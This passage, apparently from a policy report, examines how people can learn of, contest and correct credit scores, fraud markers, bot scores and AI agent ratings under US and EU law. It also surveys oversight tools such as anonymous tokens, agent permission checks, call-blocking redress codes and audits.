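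Liberman and colleagues conclude that the deletion probably did more harm than good. But they couldn't see the interest rates on individual loans, and they left out the value of knowing that a default won't stay on record forever. The relief was also temporary, since the law didn't stop bureaus from recording new defaults. Within three years, nearly as many people were in the registry as before.

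The Chilean result shows the risk of deleting accurate records. Removing a false mark, by contrast, makes the remaining records more informative, so it shouldn't make honest borrowers look riskier. But when marks are left to expire, a person with a false mark waits as long as one who really defaulted, which can be six years for a fraud marker in Britain.

Keeping accurate marks on record for less time has a drawback, since borrowers who know that lenders will soon forget a default have less reason to avoid one. Garmaise and Natividad suggest varying the period with the state of the economy, because many people default in a recession through no fault of their own.

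Systems for rating agents currently range from blockchain registries, which keep every rating permanently, to Cairn, which halves a rating's weight every three days. In Cairn's simulations, the system caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then started giving wrong answers. Those agents got little work until their bad ratings faded, after which other agents hired them again and the system had to catch them again. That is probably acceptable for cheap jobs such as looking up a price, because the same fading lets wrongly marked agents back in within weeks, but it is much harder to accept for an agent that can empty a bank account.

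## What a person can find out, correct and undo

Someone with a false mark on their record doesn't have to wait for it to expire. They can contest it, but that takes five steps:

1. Learn that a service used a score.
2. Find out who issued it.
3. Get the reasons for it.
4. Get the scorer to correct it.
5. Get the correction to everyone who received the old score.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If people had an 80% chance of completing each one, only about a third would complete all five. This is roughly how the four kinds of score compare today:

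| Step | Credit score | Fraud score or marker | Bot score | Agent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of it | Usually, from the refusal | Often only after other refusals | Seldom | Only if the agent reports it |
| Find the scorer | Usually, from the lender | Sometimes | Sometimes, from the block page | Easy on public registries, hard elsewhere |
| Get reasons | Main factors | Few or none | None | Public ratings or a secret formula |
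| Correct it | Formal dispute with a deadline | Complaint to the company that filed it | No set procedure | Reply, or ask the rater to revoke it |
| Reach recipients | Partly | Yes within a shared database | Seldom necessary, since scores change quickly | No clear duty |

Credit scores are the easiest overall to find out, correct and undo because lawmakers have been regulating them for more than half a century. A British fraud marker is much harder to discover, but it sits in a single database, so removing it there corrects it for every member that checks later. However, a bank that has already closed the person's account doesn't have to reopen it.

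### A false default in the United States

Suppose a lender refuses Ana's instalment plan because her credit file shows a default that belongs to someone else. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the lender has to tell her that it used a credit report, name the bureau, and give her the score and the main factors that lowered it. She then has 60 days to request a free copy of her file. If she disputes the default, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must delete anything it can't verify.

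The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 separately requires the lender to give Ana specific reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that her score was too low isn't enough.

These rights cover the first four steps fairly well, although the investigation is often cursory. The bureau typically asks the company that reported the default to confirm it, so the dispute can fail if the company repeats its mistake. Ana can then add a short statement to her file, but it probably won't affect her score.

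The fifth step depends partly on her. Lenders that check her file in future will see the corrected version, but she has to ask the bureau to notify those that have already seen the old one. The bureau has to notify only lenders that received her report in the past six months and employers that received it in the past two years. None of them has to reconsider its decision.

Ana has far fewer rights when a payment is declined than when a credit application is rejected, because the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act exempt most refusals to authorise a purchase on an existing account. The bank has to give her a reason if a fraud model stops her application for a new credit card, but usually not if the same model stops her from buying a washing machine with a card she already has.

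#### Bot scores and agent ratings under US law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers information about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", as well as their credit, if a company regularly supplies it to others for certain purposes. These include deciding who is eligible for credit, insurance or a job, and assessing some other transactions that a consumer starts. The Act therefore covers the databases that banks use to screen new customers, even though many of their entries have nothing to do with borrowing.

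Laws that let people see and correct records about them probably don't cover a bot score in most cases. The score estimates whether software sent a request, without describing any particular person, and a shop uses it to manage traffic. The argument for coverage would be stronger if a lender used the score to turn down loan applicants whose names it knew.

An agent's rating is harder to classify, because the law's wording supports arguments on both sides. The rating seems to fit the term "general reputation", but the reputation has to belong to an individual. A rating of an agent with a million users provides almost no information about any one of them. A rating of an agent that works only for Ana, and that a payment network can trace to her card, is much closer to a report on Ana.

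The duty to give reasons is more useful here because it depends on the lender's decision, whatever kind of data is behind it. A lender that refuses Ana credit because her agent has a low rating would have to tell her so. But if the lender's website blocks the agent before it can submit the form, the lender has received no application, and the duty probably never arises.

### When the score is already the decision

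The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data of every kind, so it applies more widely than the US credit laws. Under Article 22, software alone may not make decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

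Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data and, when Article 22 applies, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company has one month to reply and can take two more for complicated requests. If it corrects the data, it must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. People don't have to name these recipients, whereas in the United States they do.

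Lenders and credit bureaus used to benefit from a gap in these rights that let both avoid fully explaining a credit score. In the case that closed it, a German woman whose loan application had failed asked the bureau SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The lender couldn't explain the score because it had never seen the formula.

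The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score and someone else "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox) in deciding whether to deal with a person. The person can then demand reasons from the bureau, which knows the formula.

It is unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply to the company that produced it. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score is plainly relying on it, while one that treats the score as one of ten considerations may not be. The scorer can't always tell which kind of lender it is serving. A company that supplies both a score and a default rule for blocking people, as some payment processors do, would find it harder to claim that it didn't know how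 the score was used. It could still argue that being blocked from a purchase, such as a washing machine, doesn't affect anyone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

### The €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what counts as a proper reason. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it hadn't already told her.

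It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. She could not work out from this why the operator had considered her unable to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law by not explaining the score, or at least by not explaining why it couldn't. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

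CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert said this included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The agency was also to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these answers. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

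The CJEU put the case on hold until it had decided SCHUFA, and answered in February 2025. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this, because most people couldn't understand them. The agency couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and it had to make clear which of her data it had used. If the operator had received a different profile from the one CK saw, she was entitled to see that profile too, with an explanation of the difference.

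#### What would have changed the result

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, suppose a lender refuses everyone who scores below 637. Ana scores 628 because her file shows a recent change of address, which lowers her score by 12 points, and a card balance close to its limit, which lowers it by 15. The lender could tell her that she would have scored 640 if she had lived at her address for more than a year. If she has lived there for six years, she can see at once that the file is wrong. She could not have learned this from the phrase "equal weighting", and might well have missed it in the full formula.

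An explanation like this can also be selective. Ana would also have scored 643 with a lower card balance, and the lender can mention whichever fact makes its model look more sensible. Suppose her postcode lowers her score by 5 points. Changing it alone would raise her score only to 633, which is still too low, so an explanation of what would have got her accepted could leave it out, although it may be the factor that most deserves a challenge. The company's duty to make clear which data it used helps here if someone enforces it.

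#### Trade secrets go to a judge

The CJEU accepted the agency's secrecy argument only in part. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

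This is a sensible compromise, because a judge can check whether the formula matches the explanation without revealing the formula to the agency's competitors. But *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers still can't demand the protected logic directly and depend on the authority or court to release it.

The procedure is also far too burdensome for most refusals. After a final ruling in her favour, CK waited more than five years for an answer about a contract that would have cost €240 over two years. That did not end the dispute, because the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the case (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The answer mostly benefits other people, since it also binds other courts in the EU that face a similar question.

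### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rights as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes the present Article 22 as a general ban with listed exceptions and says the Commission wanted to move away from it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, read the proposal the same way.

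The Commission would have kept similar grounds for automated decisions but presented them as permissions instead of exceptions to a ban. Courts tend to read such exceptions narrowly and may read permissions more generously. *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that payment companies rely heavily on fraud analytics and credit scoring, so the difference matters a good deal to them.

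The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, did not accept this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the next version kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, keeps one part of the Commission's idea in a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read a law but doesn't create a rule by itself. The recital concerns decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. An employee could assess Ana's $600 loan in perhaps 20 minutes, so on a strict reading of that word, a lender can't claim that it needs software to do it. According to the recital, a lender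 may automate the decision even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods would work equally well, it should use the least intrusive.

Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticises the Council from the other direction. He argues that it cut back the changes to the law itself and expanded the recitals, which leaves more power with the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

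The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers changes to the rules on AI training, cookies and reporting security incidents, but mentions none to Article 22. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiations between the two cannot start until then, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

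The package could also affect how people find out their scores. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers, and a company might say that this is another purpose. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU. The Council's June draft is somewhat milder, because the company would have to show that the person had an abusive intention, for example because they offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

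### Newer European rights for borrowers and drivers

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A company that uses one to make or support decisions about people must tell them so. Article 86 also entitles a person seriously harmed by such a decision to an explanation of its main elements and the part the system played in it. This right applies even when an employee makes the final decision, so a lender couldn't avoid it by having someone approve each refusal.

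The high-risk category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A lender that runs a credit model and a fraud model on Ana's application would therefore owe her an Article 86 explanation if the credit model led to her refusal, but generally not if the fraud model did. Bot scores and agent ratings aren't on the high-risk list as such, but a system could qualify if, for example, a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for benefits.

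None of this helps Ana yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. A right that depends on the classification will probably have no effect before then.

The EU's new consumer credit directive may help borrowers sooner. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* links it to the Austrian case. The directive's rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026, and they cover many instalment plans like Ana's. If a lender has assessed a borrower automatically, she can ask for an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review its decision. If the lender refused her after checking a database, it must tell her which one.

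People who work through apps have the strongest rights specifically against reputation scores. A driver's or courier's customer ratings can decide whether they keep their account, and with it their income. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform has to give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. Workers can also take data about their work, including their ratings, to a new platform, although the new platform doesn't have to trust those ratings.

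Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR and existing labour law.

### Scores that belong to nobody in particular

Most of these rights are designed for records about a known person, but bot scores often aren't linked to one. An internet address can count as personal data under the GDPR if a website has lawful means of finding out who was using it, but that is little help when 200 shoppers share one address. If Ana asked the shop for everything it held on her address, a full answer would also expose the browsing of the other 199 shoppers.

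The GDPR doesn't require the shop to gather more information just to work out which records are hers. She can supply it herself, for example by sending the cookie in her browser and the time of the refusal. Someone who deletes cookies after every visit to protect their privacy no longer has the best evidence of which records are theirs.

Even if Ana finds the right record, it may contain no error to correct. A bot score of 20 means that the request looked automated, which may be true even if a person sent it. Similarly, a low credit score can be a reasonable estimate for a borrower who would have repaid. The right to correction covers false facts, such as another person's default, but does much less about a reasonable estimate that is wrong in one case. For that, a person needs the right to contest the decision. The shop may also have blocked Ana's address without using a score, because the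 address had sent too many requests.

A company that runs an agent with a million users can't use the GDPR to correct the agent's rating, because the regulation protects people and not companies. The users may not be able to either, since the rating isn't about any of them. A false rating could then shut out all million users without giving any of them a right to have it corrected. Someone who runs an agent only for herself has a better claim, because the agent's record is largely a record of what she asked it to do.

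Ana could still challenge the service that turned her agent away. If a council's website automatically rejects her benefits application because of the agent's rating, the rejection concerns Ana and seriously affects her, even if the rating is about the agent. Article 22 would arguably entitle her to contest the rejection, though contesting it wouldn't correct the rating.

#### Ledgers that can't delete and raters nobody can find

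Public registries such as ERC-8004's make the second and third steps easy but the last two much harder, because even revoked ratings stay on record. If an entry can be traced to a living person, the GDPR may require its erasure, but nobody can erase it from the blockchain. In 2025, European data protection authorities advised organisations to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with the law. This is good advice for new systems, but it doesn't help with records already stored.

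The practical alternative is for every scorer to ignore the false entry. If five companies compute scores from the same registry, the person has to persuade all five. A sixth company that starts up next year will use the false entry unless it checks for corrections.

Some raters can't be persuaded to change a bad rating because nobody knows who they are. The rating may come from an anonymous wallet, or from an agent whose owner left no contact details. The GDPR covers many companies outside the EU that monitor people inside it and requires most of them to appoint a representative there, but a regulator can't enforce these rules against someone it can't identify.

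In such cases, the relying service is the only party the person can appeal to. It chose to act on the rating and can admit the person despite it. But an employee reviewing the refusal may simply repeat it if all they can see is that the agent scored 38 out of 100.

### Reasons that help thieves

Companies keep their formulas secret partly to stop competitors from copying them. Companies that score fraud risk have a better reason, which is that explanations help thieves adapt. A thief with 500 stolen cards could collect 500 explanations and work out much of how the model behaves, while an honest customer might receive one explanation in a year.

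Even when the rules are secret, thieves can learn about them from each acceptance or refusal. Suppose a shop automatically refuses orders above a secret limit somewhere between $0 and $1,000. A thief who starts at $500 and halves the remaining range each time can find the limit to within $8 in seven attempts. In practice, each attempt may use up a stolen card and draw attention to his device, so secrecy still makes fraud slower and more expensive.

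The cost of explaining refusals must also be weighed against the number of people who would benefit. For example, the detector that stops 900 frauds in a million payments also refuses 9,990 honest ones. If explanations let another 100 frauds through, a shop that pays $80 for each item would lose $8,000, or about 80 cents for each honest customer who got a reason. The cardholders whose accounts the thieves used would suffer too. Nobody has published a figure for how much extra fraud explanations cause, so the actual loss could be much higher or lower.

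Fear of fraud is a reasonable ground for withholding a detection rule, but a poor one for hiding the existence of a fraud marker, which can stay on a person's record for six years. A thief could use the knowledge that a particular combination of device, amount and address triggers a refusal. Learning that a car-finance company has filed a marker about a particular application doesn't help a real fraudster, who already knows what he did, but a person who has done nothing wrong may need that information to prove it.

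In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU let an independent authority see trade secrets and other people's data that the customer can't see. Fraud prevention has some separate protection under the GDPR, which allows governments to restrict people's rights by law when this is necessary and proportionate for preventing crime, and to authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud. But the court objected to Austria's rule because it denied people access as a general rule, without looking at the individual case, and a company that answers every question with "fraud prevention" does much the same.

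Few people would ask a regulator to inspect a model because a shop declined one payment, but an inspection may be worth the wait for someone who can't open a bank account because of a marker. The regulator would need staff who understand the model, and the person would have to manage without an account in the meantime.

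## Oversight that could work

Legal rights help people only after a refusal, and few will go to court over something as small as a washing machine. Other measures could prevent some wrong scores or limit the harm they do. Some have been used for years in other industries, while others exist only as drafts.

### Making agent ratings harder to fake

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* ends with six recommendations for the next version of ERC-8004. The standard's designers would have to write most of them into the contracts, but companies that compute scores from the registry could adopt several now.

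The simplest form of oversight is a standard test of whether an agent is live, meaning that its description file opens and follows the required format. Search tools would hide agents that fail the test and give them no reputation. About 27% of the agents on Base would pass. But an agent can pass with a copied file. Around 80% of the agents on BNB Smart Chain have a valid file, but only 4% also declare a service.

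The researchers also want a public list that gives each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, so that software can determine whether a high number is good. Scorers could then no longer treat a fast response time as a poor grade. One modified version of the registry, Nuwa, already limits all ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. Someone would have to maintain the list, and an agent doing a new kind of work might have to wait for a suitable tag. But the change would remove accidental errors and place almost no burden on honest newcomers.

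Scoring agents by their median rating instead of their average protects them from sabotage better than it protects buyers from inflated scores. If an agent has ten ratings of 95, it takes ten ratings of 0 to move the median, but a single 0 lowers the average. If all of an agent's ratings are 80, however, raising its score to 90 takes as many fake ratings of 100 with a median as with an average. The researchers would therefore also limit how much any one reviewer can count.

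They would also tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is too strict at first, the registry could count ratings with and without evidence separately. A payment doesn't prove that anyone did the work, because an owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and get the money back. If a marketplace takes a 5% commission, a fake $1,000 sale costs the owner $50. Without a commission, it costs only the transaction fees. Public proof of payment also lets strangers see which agents a client has hired, which could be embarrassing if one of them gives medical or legal advice.

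The fifth recommendation is to make influence more expensive as the money at stake rises. Raters could put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating, or ratings could count for more when the rater had paid more. Both methods favour people with money. A client who lost $2 on a bad job won't risk a $20 deposit to warn others, and a household's complaint about a $40 purchase would count for much less than a company's praise for a $4,000 one.

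Finally, the registry would limit influence per owner instead of per wallet, by grouping reviewers whose money came from the same source or who share a verified identity. This would catch the operator who ran 80 wallets on Base. But strangers who use the same exchange can also appear to share a funding source, and the limit would then treat them as one reviewer. Verified identities avoid that mistake but link people's ratings to who they are.

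These changes would probably slow down new agents, because they would need to find paying customers willing to rate them before they had any record. The researchers have not built or tested their proposals, and they leave the effects on new agents to future work. It would make sense to start with fixed scales and separate counts for ratings with evidence, because these don't harm anyone honest. Limits per owner are riskier and should reduce the weight of suspicious ratings before anyone uses them to delete ratings.

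### Proof without a name

Anonymous credentials offer a way to limit each person without finding out who they are. Privacy Pass, a standard system for websites, has four roles. An attester checks something about the visitor, and an issuer signs tokens for those who pass. The client, which is the visitor's browser or agent, keeps the tokens and presents them to the origin, which is the website. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the procedure:

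1. The client passes the attester's check, for example by solving a challenge.
2. The client picks a long random number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number and sends back the result.
4. The client removes the disguise, which leaves the original number with a valid signature. Together they form a token.
5. The client later gives the token to a website, which checks the signature and makes sure that it hasn't seen the number before.

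The client can remove the disguise without spoiling the signature because of how the arithmetic works. In one common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses d so that raising a number to the power of e and then d gives the original number back. The client's random number is m, and it uses a second random number, r, as the disguise. Every result is the remainder after division by N:

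disguised number = m × rᵉ

signed by the issuer = (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r

after dividing by r = mᵈ

Suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the client picks m = 5 and r = 2. The client multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the power of 7, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns that. The client divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. The website cubes 14 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches m and shows that the signature is genuine. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the website sees only 5 and 14, so they can't tell from these numbers whose token it is, even if they work together. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long.

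A token can separate Ana from the 200 shoppers who share her internet address. If one of them attacks the shop, the shop can block requests without tokens and still let her in. Cloudflare handles billions of tokens a day, so the basic system works at scale, but that figure doesn't measure how many wrongful refusals the tokens prevent.

Tokens are hard to take back. If a client collects 100 tokens and starts an attack after using two, the website can block the requests it catches but can't cancel the other 98, because nothing identifies them as that client's. The client also needs a separate signature for every token, which uses about 500 kilobytes of data per 1,000 requests.

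The Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), a newer design, addresses part of this problem. The client contacts the issuer once and can then make a fixed number of single-use proofs, such as 100 per website. It can use several at once, and websites can't link the proofs to one another.

An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) works like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. On each visit, the client proves that its balance is above zero, and the website deducts a credit and issues a new credential with the reduced balance. The website never sees the balance, which it could otherwise use to recognise the client. Because the website must renew the credential each time, it could reward good behaviour with more credits and give none after an attack, so a visitor could build a good reputation without being identified.

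In both designs, the issuer and the website need the same secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only on websites that use Cloudflare. Designers could remove this restriction, but the credentials would then take more work to create and check.

The same technique could stop one abusive user from ruining an agent's standing for everyone else. Cloudflare suggests that the company running the agent act as the attester and limit each user to, for example, 100 tokens an hour. Websites could then restrict a heavy user without blocking the whole platform. The company would have a reason to be strict, because issuers could stop trusting it if it let users have too many tokens.

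Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose something similar for whole bots in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. An attester would vet each bot against published criteria, such as being run by a registered company or paying $100. A website would learn which attester had approved the bot but not which bot it was. It could limit the bot's requests, but it couldn't ban that particular bot, audit it or build a rating for it.

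This is deliberate, since Rescorla and Barnes want to make it harder for websites to discriminate against individual bots. Websites therefore have to judge the attesters instead, and a website that distrusts a lenient attester will shut out every bot that attester approved. The $100 is trivial for a company but a lot for someone who built an agent to buy one washing machine. The draft includes a warning that it has not yet had much security analysis.

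#### Decentralised, anonymous and accountable

Cloudflare describes the underlying difficulty as a trilemma, in which a system for controlling access can have only two of three properties:

- The web today is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so websites can't hold visitors accountable.
- Logging in with an account from another company is decentralised and accountable, but it reveals who the visitor is.
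- A system that is anonymous and accountable would probably need an organisation to make rules and enforce them. No widely used system does this for visitors.

The trilemma is a rule of thumb, and Cloudflare's own plans aim for all three properties. The company calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web, wants visitors to stay anonymous and is developing tools to hold them accountable. It admits that it doesn't fully know how to build the open network of issuers this would require.

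Cloudflare also warns that websites could begin to require the proofs that these tools make possible. For example, a token that today shows that someone solved a puzzle could later show that they own an approved phone. Cloudflare writes that "we should stop" if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable evidence, so that people can no longer get onto the web with a home-made device or browser.

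The test is clear, but Cloudflare doesn't explain who would apply it. The company sells bot detection, issues credentials and would gain if websites had to join its network to accept them. It plausibly argues that websites without such tools will make people log in to read anything. Still, Cloudflare shouldn't decide whether to stop, because it profits from continuing. Browser makers could help by refusing to pass on some kinds of proof, such as who made the device, even when a website demands it.

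### Limiting the action instead of the agent

Credentials do little about an agent that uses Ana's own browser and looks exactly like her. Loosemore's briefing proposes a different approach, which he calls Know Your Agent. Before a service carries out an important request, it runs three checks:

1. Who sent this? The service checks the operator's digital signature.
2. What did the person allow? The permission must cover this exact action, and it must not have expired or been cancelled.
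3. What are the service's own limits? These can include spending caps, a list of allowed actions and a fresh "are you sure?" to the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the service acts on it and sends the person a receipt, so they can see what the agent did and challenge it. If the request fails, the service refuses politely and gives a reason.

Suppose Ana permits her agent to buy one washing machine for under $600 by Friday. If the agent tries to add a $90 warranty to a $580 machine, the second check fails, however good the agent's rating is. If the agent receives a clear reason for the failure, it can drop the warranty and try again.

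In Loosemore's diagram, the service turns away requests without a signature, but he expects many agents to send requests without one. For those, the service has to depend on the third check. A bank that asks Ana to confirm every large payment to a new recipient is safer whether the request came from her, her agent or a thief. The bank doesn't have to decide who sent the request, so it has less reason to block people who merely look suspicious.

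The same approach could have saved Ana's parking appeal. Accepting an appeal does little harm, so the council could record it on day 27 and give her a week to confirm it. It could keep its stricter checks for requests that are harder to reverse, such as withdrawing the appeal.

Limits can fail too. A cap of $500 per payment doesn't stop ten payments of $450, so a service also needs a daily cap. If an agent asks a user to confirm 30 things a week, the user will probably start approving them without reading. Some actions can't be undone, and a service that promises refunds has to decide who pays for them.

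There is little evidence so far of how this works in practice. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed instructions, restricted payments and proper records can work together, but he doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. The approach also doesn't help public bodies handle large numbers of objections. One Dutch municipality received five times as many objections to property-tax valuations after a company launched an AI platform to file them. A council in that position may be tempted to use scores to decide which objections to read.

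British regulators have begun to press for such limits. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the Financial Conduct Authority called in November for clear limits on agents to protect consumers. Two weeks earlier, the country's four main digital regulators had told companies in a letter to talk to them "early and openly" when launching personal agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, welcomed the letter but knew of no published government position on agents that use public services.

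### Telling people about a block

Loosemore's politely explained refusal helps only if the explanation reaches the person refused. American phone companies have faced this problem because their software for blocking suspicious calls also blocks some calls from pharmacies, schools and other legitimate callers. The caller often isn't the blocking company's customer, just as Ana isn't a customer of the company that gives her a bot score.

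The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, protects phone companies from liability for blocking calls if they meet certain conditions. The eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations, lists what a company must do when its software blocks calls:

- It must publish a single point of contact for complaints and investigate them free of charge.
- If a caller makes a credible complaint and the company finds that it made a mistake, it must promptly stop blocking the number.
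- It must immediately send back a code to show that it blocked the call.
- If one of its own customers asks, it must generally provide a list of the calls to that customer it blocked in the past 28 days. It has three business days to do so.

Websites could benefit from copying the last rule, which lets the person who missed a call discover the mistake even if the caller never complains. A shop that regularly received a list of the orders its fraud software had refused might likewise recognise some good customers.

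The rule about codes shows how a technical detail can make a right almost useless. The FCC introduced the rule in 2020 but temporarily let companies use a general code that meant only "decline". Another permitted code told callers that software had blocked them, but companies used it without identifying who was responsible or explaining how to complain. A call can pass through several networks, so callers had to work out for themselves which company had blocked it. One company, TCN, told the regulator that diagnosing and reporting a single mistaken block took 10 to 20 hours, according to the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025).

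The FCC therefore ordered companies to adopt a new code, 603+, which carries the words "Network Blocked" and contact details for complaints. Every company along the call's path has to pass it on. The FCC's deadline was March 25, 2026, more than five years after the original rule. Calls that cross older parts of the phone network can still lose the details.

The industry has since set itself deadlines for handling complaints. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026) allows two business days for ordinary complaints and one for critical ones, such as those about urgent calls from doctors. Participating companies commit to meeting these deadlines in at least 95% of valid cases. They also agree not to charge callers, make them open an account or use their complaints for marketing. The same deadlines apply to complaints about warning labels such as "Scam likely". It is too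 early to tell how well companies will keep these promises.

It is also unclear how often robocall blocking tools block calls by mistake. TransNexus' *FCC issues staff report on robocall blocking tools* gives estimates of 0.2% to 0.3% of all calls that software analysed. ACA International cites research in which blocking stopped more than 21% of calls from lawful callers. The two figures can't describe the same mix of calls, and both sources have a commercial interest, since TransNexus sells blocking software and ACA International lobbies for debt collectors.

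A website could send a similar code when it refuses someone because of a score. The code could include the scorer's name and an address for complaints without revealing the rule, so a thief would learn very little from it. Ana's agent could then tell her more than that the order failed. But browsers, agents and the companies between them and the website would all have to handle the code the same way. Phone companies took years to agree on theirs, even with a regulator pushing them.

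#### Lessons from email blocklists

Mail servers have long consulted shared lists of internet addresses that send spam. One organisation puts an address on its list, and many others then refuse mail from that address. Lewis and Sergeant (2012) note in *DNSBL Practice* (RFC 6471) that services also use such lists to control access to websites and check transactions. They believe most of their advice applies to almost all of these lists.

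The guide recommends that operators publish their criteria for adding and removing addresses and respond quickly to removal requests, according to Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012). It also advises mail administrators to avoid lists that charge for removal. This is wise because an operator that earns money from removals has a reason to list too many addresses.

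An early draft published by the IETF recommended that listings be temporary and that operators keep a record of their decisions. It also called for similar criteria for listing and removal. For example, if three spam messages are enough to put an address on the list, its owner shouldn't need a year of perfect behaviour to get off it.

The guide is voluntary, and there are no good figures on how many operators follow it. It depends on mail administrators to abandon badly run lists. They have some reason to, because their own users complain when wanted mail goes missing. A shop faces less of this pressure, since a customer it wrongly turns away may buy elsewhere instead of complaining.

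### Audits and human reviewers

Complaints reveal only the mistakes that people notice and report. An audit can find others, especially if it compares groups. Suppose a website wrongly refuses 1% of 95,000 honest visitors with ordinary connections and 5% of 5,000 honest visitors with shared connections. The overall error rate of 1.2% looks acceptable, but visitors with shared connections are wrongly refused five times as often as the others.

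It is hard to know which of the people the scorer refused were honest. An outside auditor could recruit honest volunteers and have them try to open an account. With 500 volunteers on each kind of connection, the auditor would expect about 5 wrongful refusals in one group and 25 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The auditor wouldn't need the scorer's formula or anyone's customer records, but would need separate samples for small groups, such as people who use screen readers.

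Public audits have improved other kinds of software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing people's sex from photographs. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been in the first audit, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. Publicity probably explains some of the gap between these two companies and the three audited earlier. Bot scores and agent ratings still lack a well-known audit of this kind.

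#### Do reviewers correct the machine?

The evidence on human review is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who handle reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score for each case. A technical fault once caused the system to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family.

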